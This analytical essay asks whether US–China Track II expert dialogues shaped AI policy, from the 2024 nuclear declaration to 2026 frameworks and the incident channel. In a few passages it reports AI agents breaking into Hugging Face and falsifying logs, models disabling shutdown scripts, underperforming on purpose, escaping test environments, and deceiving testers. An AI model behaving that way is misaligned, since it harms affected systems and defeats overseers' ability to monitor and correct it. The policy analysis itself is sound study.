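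Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with the AI race, which he said the United States must keep winning. That same week, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Trump was apparently willing to agree on human involvement because he did not think it would make the United States lose its lead. This fits Powell's view that states' concern about relative gains depends on the subject.

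### Did the November round meet, and does the channel work?

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin on what the talks should cover, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as upcoming. Neither government appears to have published an account of the meeting by 5 December. They may have postponed it or met without announcing it.

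There is no sign yet that the incident channel works. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. He says the two must then agree on when to notify each other, and both will probably need technical staff for the job.

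Experts disagree on what should trigger an alert. Triolo suggests one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. During a recent safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Triolo's trigger would cover that incident if the agents reached computers in either country, but Chan's probably would not unless the break-in caused serious harm.

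The militaries' experience suggests that setting up the channel could take some time. In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and managing military crises, but they had not finished it by early December. The Korea Times attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration. The two militaries already have working groups on these subjects, which met in Washington and Shanghai in November, while the AI channel has no publicly known equivalent.

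### What the experts had agreed before Lima

The nuclear declaration is the best candidate for a case of Track II influence on AI policy, because experts from both countries had agreed on the same principle beforehand. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who takes part in dialogues on military AI, told KPBS that the declaration was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". The KPBS article's summary makes the weaker claim that the informal discussions "helped tee up" the agreement, which would be true even if they had only made it a little easier to reach.

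The timing is consistent with either claim. Shortly before the Geneva talks, Brookings reported that its experts and their Tsinghua counterparts, who had by then met nine times, shared the understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. The two presidents adopted nearly the same principle about six months later. In process tracing terms, each claim passes a hoop test, since it would have failed if the experts had agreed only after the governments did.

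According to Brookings, the experts worked discreetly partly to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly on these questions. Track II could plausibly have mattered in this way even though the idea was simple. For example, a Chinese participant could have reported that the Americans meant what they said about nuclear decisions and were not trying to learn how Chinese command systems worked. No public record shows that anyone did so.

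The governments adopted only part of what the experts had agreed. The Brookings–Tsinghua group also held that weapons using AI should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to use proportionate force. On these wider questions, Biden and Xi said in Lima only that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. Anyone who argues that Track II was decisive must explain why only the nuclear item became a specific commitment, probably because it required the smallest concessions from the two governments.

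### Other explanations for the nuclear declaration

The Pentagon had already committed itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In early May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. Track II therefore did not give the American government a new aim, and if it changed anyone's position, it must have been China's.

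Agreeing was also easy for both countries because neither had to give up a weapon or admit inspectors, and there was no sign that either wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. But that does not explain why the presidents agreed in November when their officials had not done so in Geneva, where the promise would have been just as easy to make.

The leaders' wish for a result explains the timing better than Track II does. Biden had about two months left in office, and Lima was his last meeting with Xi as president. A declaration that humans would control nuclear weapons was easy to announce and hard to criticise. Track II talks had been going on for five years, so they cannot by themselves explain why agreement came that month.

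Official talks may also have led to the nuclear agreement, which aisafetychina says the Geneva meeting "produced". If Hass is right about how badly that meeting went, it may have contributed little. But Hass takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so he is not a neutral judge of official talks. Diplomats could also have continued the discussion in other meetings after Geneva failed.

Track II could still have been necessary even if all these explanations are partly right. The United States may have asked because of its own policy, the two leaders may have wanted an agreement because Biden's term was ending, and Chinese officials may have felt safe agreeing because of Track II. Or Chinese officials may have seen on their own that they would give up little, and would have agreed without Track II.

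### How much a participant's testimony is worth

Shanahan's testimony deserves some weight because he attended such meetings. But participants who spend years discussing a principle and then see two presidents adopt it will often sincerely believe that they helped, whether or not they did. They know what happened in their own meetings but usually not what officials were saying to each other.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this reduces the value of the testimony. Suppose that, given the other explanations, there is a 30 per cent chance that the declaration would not have come in November 2024 without Track II. Suppose also that a participant would say what Shanahan said with a probability of 80 per cent if the claim is true and 60 per cent if it is false. The probability of the claim after hearing the testimony is then

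(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.24 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 36 per cent.

In 100 hypothetical cases of this kind, the claim would be true in 30, and participants would credit Track II in 24 of those. It would be false in the other 70, and participants would credit Track II in 42 of those. The claim would therefore be true in only 24 of the 66 cases in which participants credit Track II.

The result depends on how much more likely the testimony is when the claim is true than when it is false. If participants gave Track II credit in only 20 per cent of cases where it did not deserve it, the same testimony would raise the probability from 30 to about 63 per cent. A second participant who agreed with Shanahan would raise the original 36 per cent to about 43 if the two accounts were independent. The accounts probably would not be independent, since participants in these dialogues talk to each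 other and may have attended the same meetings.

The weaker claim, that Track II helped a little, was more probable before the testimony. If its initial probability was 60 per cent, the same testimony raises it to about 67 per cent. It is reasonable to think both that the dialogue probably helped and that the declaration would probably have been made without it.

Better evidence would be something unlikely to exist if Track II had not mattered. An internal Chinese memorandum from before the Lima meeting that recommended agreement because of what Chinese experts had heard from the Americans would be very strong evidence. Suppose researchers had a 40 per cent chance of finding such a memorandum if the claim is true, and a 2 per cent chance if it is false. Finding it would raise the claim's probability from 30 to about 90 per cent. Failing to find it would prove little, as with the missing Soviet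 records on Pugwash.

An account from a Chinese negotiator would also help, especially one who had opposed the declaration and could say what changed. So would distinctive wording that appeared first in a Track II draft and then in an official one. "Human control" is too common a phrase for this purpose. Evidence that Chinese officials had privately accepted the principle before the Brookings–Tsinghua talks began in 2019 would lower the probability, because Track II could not then have persuaded them of it.

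### Whether Track II helped to bring about the 2026 steps

The case that Track II influenced policy is weaker for the 2026 steps, because new AI systems and incidents offer a strong alternative explanation. The unofficial dialogues continued through two years in which the governments held no AI talks, so something else probably explains why the governments changed course when they did.

The most obvious candidate is Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed both governments that spring. During Trump's visit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos in an essay as an example of how fast AI was advancing. The South China Morning Post (2026) also attributed the two governments' growing concern to the possible misuse of increasingly powerful systems. By Xi's visit in September, AI agents had broken into computer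 systems, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that they would slow some of their work, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

Experts had been asking for talks. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the official dialogue, and in Munich in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. The Chinese think tank's essay also cited the *International AI Safety Report*, so the scientists' assessment had reached at least one institution close to policy. But the essay also used Mythos to make its case, and there is no way to tell which mattered more to its readers.

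The incident channel looks more like an expert idea. On 12 May, four months before the governments agreed to it, the leading Track II participant Xiao Qian of Tsinghua published a proposal for communication mechanisms for AI incidents. Xiao also proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluations. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials had thus taken up two of Xiao's proposals.

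The order of events does not show that they got these items from Xiao. According to a Reuters report cited by a research centre at Fudan University, people in the Trump administration said before the May summit that Trump's diplomatic team already wanted a formal channel for communicating about AI to avoid accidental conflict. The team could have heard the idea from someone in a Track II meeting before Xiao published it, but it also had the Cold War hotline as a model. OpenAI called for similar channels in September.

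The overlap between Xiao's list and the official agenda is therefore weak evidence of Track II influence. If the overlap were 90 per cent likely with such influence and 70 per cent likely without it, finding the overlap would raise an initial 30 per cent estimate of the probability of influence to only about 36 per cent. A match on an unusual detail would be stronger evidence, such as a threshold for alerts that experts had worked out together and the governments later used. The governments have not published a threshold, so nobody can make this comparison yet.

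Some evidence also suggests that Track II participants were not closely involved in preparing the September results. About a week before the summit, experts told KPBS that the two presidents had little chance of changing the relationship on AI. The experts may have known about the planned channel and kept quiet, or thought it too minor to count. But Scott Kennedy described a vacuum of leadership when officials were about to announce the channel.

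Governments had some influence on the unofficial dialogues. Before the summit, Sarah Beran said the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations was considering using whatever the two presidents said about AI to start its next discussion. In November Bessent chose the Committee as the audience for his speech on the coming talks. The Committee evidently has access to senior officials, but on this occasion Bessent was telling the experts what the government planned.

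Track II may have contributed indirectly to the Shenzhen understanding. The Brookings–Tsinghua experts had agreed by 2024 that AI weapons need human oversight, and Biden and Xi had already made a narrower promise about nuclear decisions. If Track II helped bring about that promise, it also helped create a precedent for Trump and Xi. However, no participant or official in the published accounts credits Track II with the outcome in Shenzhen.

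### What participants think Track II can do

Defenders of Track II make different claims for it. R. David Edelman, of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, makes a fairly modest case in the Brookings podcast. He says that a Track II dialogue can never claim more access than official talks have, and hopes that it contributes better ideas than officials would otherwise get. He thinks the dialogue depends on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other on AI, and that the wider political relationship can set it back at any time.

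Hass says he has heard scepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it. He found progress in the AI dialogue "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements. He expects official talks to follow the same pattern, with progress depending on where the two countries see shared vulnerability, risk and interest. If he is right, experts can prepare for an opportunity, but its timing depends heavily on events.

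Kennedy puts more emphasis on governments. He told KPBS that Track II can make each country's policy circles more aware of the other's red lines and decision-making. But he said the dialogues need some support from both governments to work and are "not going to solve the giant problems on their own". Samm Sacks thought the best thing the governments could do was signal at a high level that they needed to work together on AI safety and on cyber and biological risks.

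Kennedy and Sacks are harder to reconcile with Shanahan than Edelman is. Shanahan credits the experts with making an agreement between presidents possible, while Kennedy and Sacks think the experts' work depends on political leaders. Both could be true at different times, but most of the visible movement in 2026 came from political leaders. The presidents agreed to talk, Bessent and He Lifeng took charge, and the dialogues then adjusted to what the leaders had announced.

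According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a Council panel discussion that the September results may be close to the most the relationship will allow, because the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic short-term goal is to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do to reduce them at home.

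## Whether expert consensus has changed domestic AI rules

No agreement between Washington and Beijing binds an AI company. Only domestic law can do that, so any binding rule that Track II dialogue has led to should appear in one country's laws or regulations. Experts who want such a rule need only persuade their own government. A Chinese scientist who came home from a dialogue convinced that developers should test for loss of control could press Beijing to require the tests, whatever Washington did.

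### How Chinese experts built a safety institute

Chinese experts' most visible success has been creating the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Some writers translate its name as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

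By the late 2010s, a few Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI. In 2021 a committee chaired by Xue Lan, which advised the science ministry, published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. Contacts abroad then increased. In May 2023 Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chinese scientists joined the first IDAIS meeting in October. In November the Chinese government attended the British summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes.

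The new institutes gave the Chinese experts a model and a reason to copy it, since China had no equivalent body to deal with them. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists warmed to the idea of a Chinese institute in response to comments by Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The following month the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of establishing a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared that already claimed the title. The eventual solution was a coalition, CnAISDA, which spared the government from choosing a winner. It brings together universities, laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry, and it debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

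Three of the people most closely connected with China's AI safety body, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, had taken part in Track II dialogues. Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. However, the most important foreign contacts were probably official. The Chinese experts were copying institutes that two governments had unveiled at the Bletchley summit. The summit would have given China a reason to want a counterpart even without the scientists' dialogues, which offered no institute to imitate. The dialogues more likely helped by giving a few well-connected people the foreign contacts and standing to run such a body.

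CnAISDA has very little power. It does not test frontier models itself. Several of its members test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but they did so before they joined. In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website at the time was only in English, and its name seems to vary with the audience, because "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

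The study attributes the government's support mainly to its wish to take part in international discussions of AI. This is weak evidence for the third premise, that experts change what a government wants, because Beijing already wanted a seat at such meetings and the experts found a way to get one that put no new duties on Chinese companies. Two of the study's authors have a stake in unofficial contacts, since Guest co-wrote the organisers' handbook and Singer convenes dialogues between American and Chinese experts. Their finding that the association has so few powers is more credible because it goes against that interest.

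The association may also be losing its international role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new China-led world body would take over as the country's main vehicle for AI safety abroad. That body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, was founded in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

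Chinese companies have taken up another foreign idea more widely. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which they would act to reduce a risk. Only three Chinese companies ever signed, but 17, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a version drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. This is what Kaye meant by filtering, or making a foreign idea one's own. The commitments remain voluntary, and again the original came from an official summit.

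### Frontier risks in China's rules

China has binding rules on AI, but it wrote most of them for other reasons. Its 2021 and 2022 regulations cover recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out safety assessments, which Singer and colleagues describe as mainly a way to keep out politically sensitive content. Companies take these rules seriously. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026, notes that companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 until the rules were final.

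Risks such as loss of control entered Chinese policy through the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no legal force. The standards committee TC260 has issued a version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from America's standards institute. The table lists the three versions alongside laws and policies issued around the same time.

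| Document | Frontier risks covered | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Few; assessments focus on political content | Binding |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | AI that copies itself, gathers resources and seeks power | Guidance |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in AI's intelligence; help with weapons of mass destruction | Guidance |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | A general clause on AI | Binding, but with no new requirements |
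| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Sets duties for developers; penalties unclear |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Models that resist shutdown or deceive testers; AI that improves itself | Guidance |
| Safety standard for AI agents | Still in drafting | Mandatory once adopted |

The framework is aimed at a domestic audience as well as a foreign one. Sheehan and Singer point out that the regulator launched the 2025 version at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting that could have given it an international audience. They also expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Four months after the first framework was released, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. But the standards that had taken effect by October 2025 covered the labelling of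 AI-generated content, a familiar concern of Chinese regulators, rather than loss of control.

Other official documents gave extreme risks less attention. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety group, notes that new guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention extreme risks only briefly, and that the revised Cybersecurity Law imposes no new duties. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon.

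China's government moved closer to binding rules in 2026. According to CNA, the May policy on AI agents requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and says users should keep the final decision. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says the mandatory standard now being drafted would be the world's first of its kind. On 3 November, a senior official at the state planning agency said it was speeding up legislation to cover AI from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report, adds that the official wants companies to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws. Requiring this would supply the information that the planned US–China incident channel needs.

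These measures reflect the scientists' view of the risks more than their proposed solutions. The IDAIS statement from Beijing called for registration of large training runs and proof of safety from developers, whereas China's measures mostly leave developers free to build more capable models as long as they can intervene when something goes wrong. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes promoting innovation the first priority, although it also calls for research on common principles for dealing with catastrophic risks. When the heads of American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

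Officials can also use the language of safety for other ends. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on advanced AI, partly to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers models with at least two trillion parameters that companies trained on sensitive data, and models that rank among the world's ten best. The draft would not stop a company from training such a model. It would also exempt technology already in the public domain and offer automatic licences for some open-source exports, so it would do little to keep openly published models from terrorists. The ministry more likely wants to control exports of a valuable technology.

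### Who put loss of control into the framework

The first framework appeared six months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing. It warns that future AI might copy itself and seek external power, which echoes two of the meeting's red lines. The warning was also fairly new, since Siddiqui and colleagues had found less about such dangers in Chinese documents collected in April 2024 than in American ones.

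But officials could have got this idea from sources other than the Beijing statement. Xue's committee had written human control into its ethical norms two years before the first IDAIS meeting, and Yao and Xue had also argued for it in a May 2024 *Science* article with Western colleagues. The framework also includes a concern about AI becoming self-aware, which is not among the red lines, so its drafters evidently had other sources too.

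The drafters' identities are better evidence. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis, counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies that worked on the 2026 version. The acknowledgements in the 2025 version include Alibaba and Huawei. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that concern about AI safety grew first among China's leading scientists and then, to some extent, among its top policymakers. This supports the second premise, that expert understanding reaches decision-makers, but these experts were mostly Chinese and advising their own government.

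Some of the 2026 framework's wording seems to have come from the party's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior party leaders, held a study session on AI. The official account included a call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The framework repeats all three in the same order and adds that AI must always remain under human control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* identifies the expert who briefed the leaders at that session as Zheng Nanning and reports that three months later he warned that AI might escape control by improving itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about AI for several years, discussed safety privately with Chinese officials at about the same time. A foreign scientist can therefore sometimes reach Chinese officials without going through a dialogue participant.

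Incidents also help explain the latest version. TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately underperformed in tests, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. The cases come from industry reports, which Chinese officials could have read without attending any meeting.

Dialogue with foreign scientists probably made it easier for Chinese experts to raise extreme risks, by showing that respected people elsewhere took those risks seriously. The first warning may have come earlier as a result. There is no sign that the dialogue caused any binding rule.

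### The American order and its revocation

The United States went from few rules on frontier AI to a partial system and back again in little more than a year. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results. Days later, at Bletchley, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute.

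The dates make it unlikely that Track II dialogue did much to shape the order. IDAIS first met in the month the order was issued, when officials must already have written most of it. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was four years old, but it dealt with national security, not the duties of private companies. Americans had also been warning about AI at home for months. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recalls that OpenAI's chief executive warned Congress of human extinction in May 2023, soon after a prominent open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems.

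American companies had also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. According to Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, the Group of Seven rich democracies based their own code of conduct for AI developers largely on these commitments. Here the ideas moved from domestic policy to an international forum, the opposite of the direction that the case for Track II depends on.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. He could do so alone because Congress had never made the order's contents law. In Adler and Haas's terms, the policy was selected but did not persist. The safety institute lost its founding director and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept many of its functions, but the administration told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign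 governments. Six months later, the international network of safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name, according to China Focus.

In 2025 Congress considered overriding most state laws on AI without passing federal ones to replace them. OhmyNews reported in September 2026 that the United States still had no uniform federal rules and relied instead on state laws, notably California's, and companies' own safety policies. Members of Congress were by then discussing audits of developers, emergency off-switches and even a ban on developing superintelligence, but they had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December.

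### Companies, voters and incidents

Voters had the most direct effect on the American order, because the 2024 election replaced a president who wanted it with one who did not, though AI was hardly the main issue. Kraus finds that some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, accused a non-profit of promoting safety standards in line with what he called Biden-era censorship on race and gender. Scientists who warned about pathogens or runaway systems could lose their audience because the same phrase also covered bias and misinformation. Agreement with Chinese colleagues could not have solved this problem and may have made them look worse.

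Industry pressure is harder to measure in Washington, but France offers a clear example. France had proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. By then the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister for digital affairs, was warning that the Act could kill the company. The reversal came a year before Trump's election, so the election cannot explain it.

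Incidents have pushed American policy the other way. The Trump administration set up its classified process for judging models' cyber capabilities in June 2026, after the alarm over Mythos. Scientists at IDAIS had already been recommending tests for dangerous capabilities since 2024. Domestic experts certainly helped, since the process needed people to design the tests.

### Kalish's explanation

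In *Existential Risk*, a government thesis at William & Mary, Kalish (2025) asks why an international coalition of researchers and advocates failed to gain lasting influence on AI policy. The thesis applies the theory of epistemic communities to case studies of the United States and China between 2015 and 2024.

Kalish argues that the AI safety movement acquired many features of an epistemic community, but that competition between great powers limited what it could achieve. In the United States, the Biden administration was at first receptive to safety regulation, but political division, pressure to deregulate and a renewed emphasis on deploying AI for strategic advantage then undid much of the progress. The Chinese state supported principles of AI ethics and gave some experts a role in its institutions, but its policies put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes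 that governments can sideline even a robust community of experts when its aims conflict with their ideas of power and technological dominance.

Events since 2024 support the American half of this account fairly well. The order was revoked, the institute has a different purpose and Congress has passed no replacement. This is a weaker test than it looks, because Kalish finished the thesis in April 2025, three months after the revocation. The events of 2026 were harder to foresee, and their support for the account is more mixed. The US government has resumed testing frontier models, but mainly for threats to its own security, as Kalish's argument would lead one to expect.

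The claim about China has held up less well. The binding rules still deal mostly with political content, as Kalish says, but the regulator has warned about loss of control in three successive frameworks, and officials are drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents. Competition with the United States has made Beijing hostile to slowing development, but it may also have given Beijing a reason to take dangerous models seriously. In September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos could endanger the country's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security.

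Kalish's choice of cases also makes the explanation hard to test. The United States and China are each other's main rivals in AI, so comparing them cannot show whether the experts would have done better without rivalry. Some of the causes in the thesis, such as disagreement between American parties over regulation and the Chinese Communist Party's censorship of chatbots, can operate without a foreign rival.

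It is also doubtful whether the movement was as robust as the argument requires. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes an "AI safety epistemic community" that sustains itself partly through web forums and career advice. Experts still lack an accepted test for dangerous models, and neither the forums nor the career advice supplies one. A government could hesitate for that reason, which a researcher who looked only at power politics would miss.

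### Britain as a comparison

Britain is a useful comparison because it is not competing with China or the United States to build the most powerful models. It also hired from the same network of experts. Jade Leung of the government's safety institute had worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum had also worked there, and Brian Tse was once an affiliate of the centre.

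In early 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute tests, for instance, whether models would help a novice launch a cyberattack, and studies how developers could show that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It survived the change of government in 2024 and still examines leading models from abroad. CNA reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around one of its test environments in August 2026.

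Experts thus gained more in Britain than in either rival country, including a budget, technical staff and a place inside government. Their influence on ministers' decision to create the institute is less certain. The money for the taskforce came before the institute existed, so some experts may have joined because ministers had already decided to act. Once inside, they could at least affect what the institute tested.

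None of this amounted to regulation. The institute cannot forbid the release of a model, and companies give it early access voluntarily. In 2025 the government kept postponing AI legislation and published a plan to exploit AI's economic opportunities. Britain still had no dedicated AI law in December 2026. After the Paris summit the institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

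Britain is outside the race between the United States and China, yet it was not among the first to adopt binding AI rules. This suggests that rivalry is not the main obstacle to such rules, and that it does more to explain why expert institutions are fragile in Washington and weak in Beijing than why frontier AI remains lightly regulated. Governments outside the race still want investment and worry about driving companies away.

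The rivalry affects Britain too, because it depends on American technology and trade. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and other measures in response to foreign rules that he thought discriminated against American technology companies. A British minister convinced by the scientists would still have had to consider how Washington might react to a law restricting OpenAI or Google.
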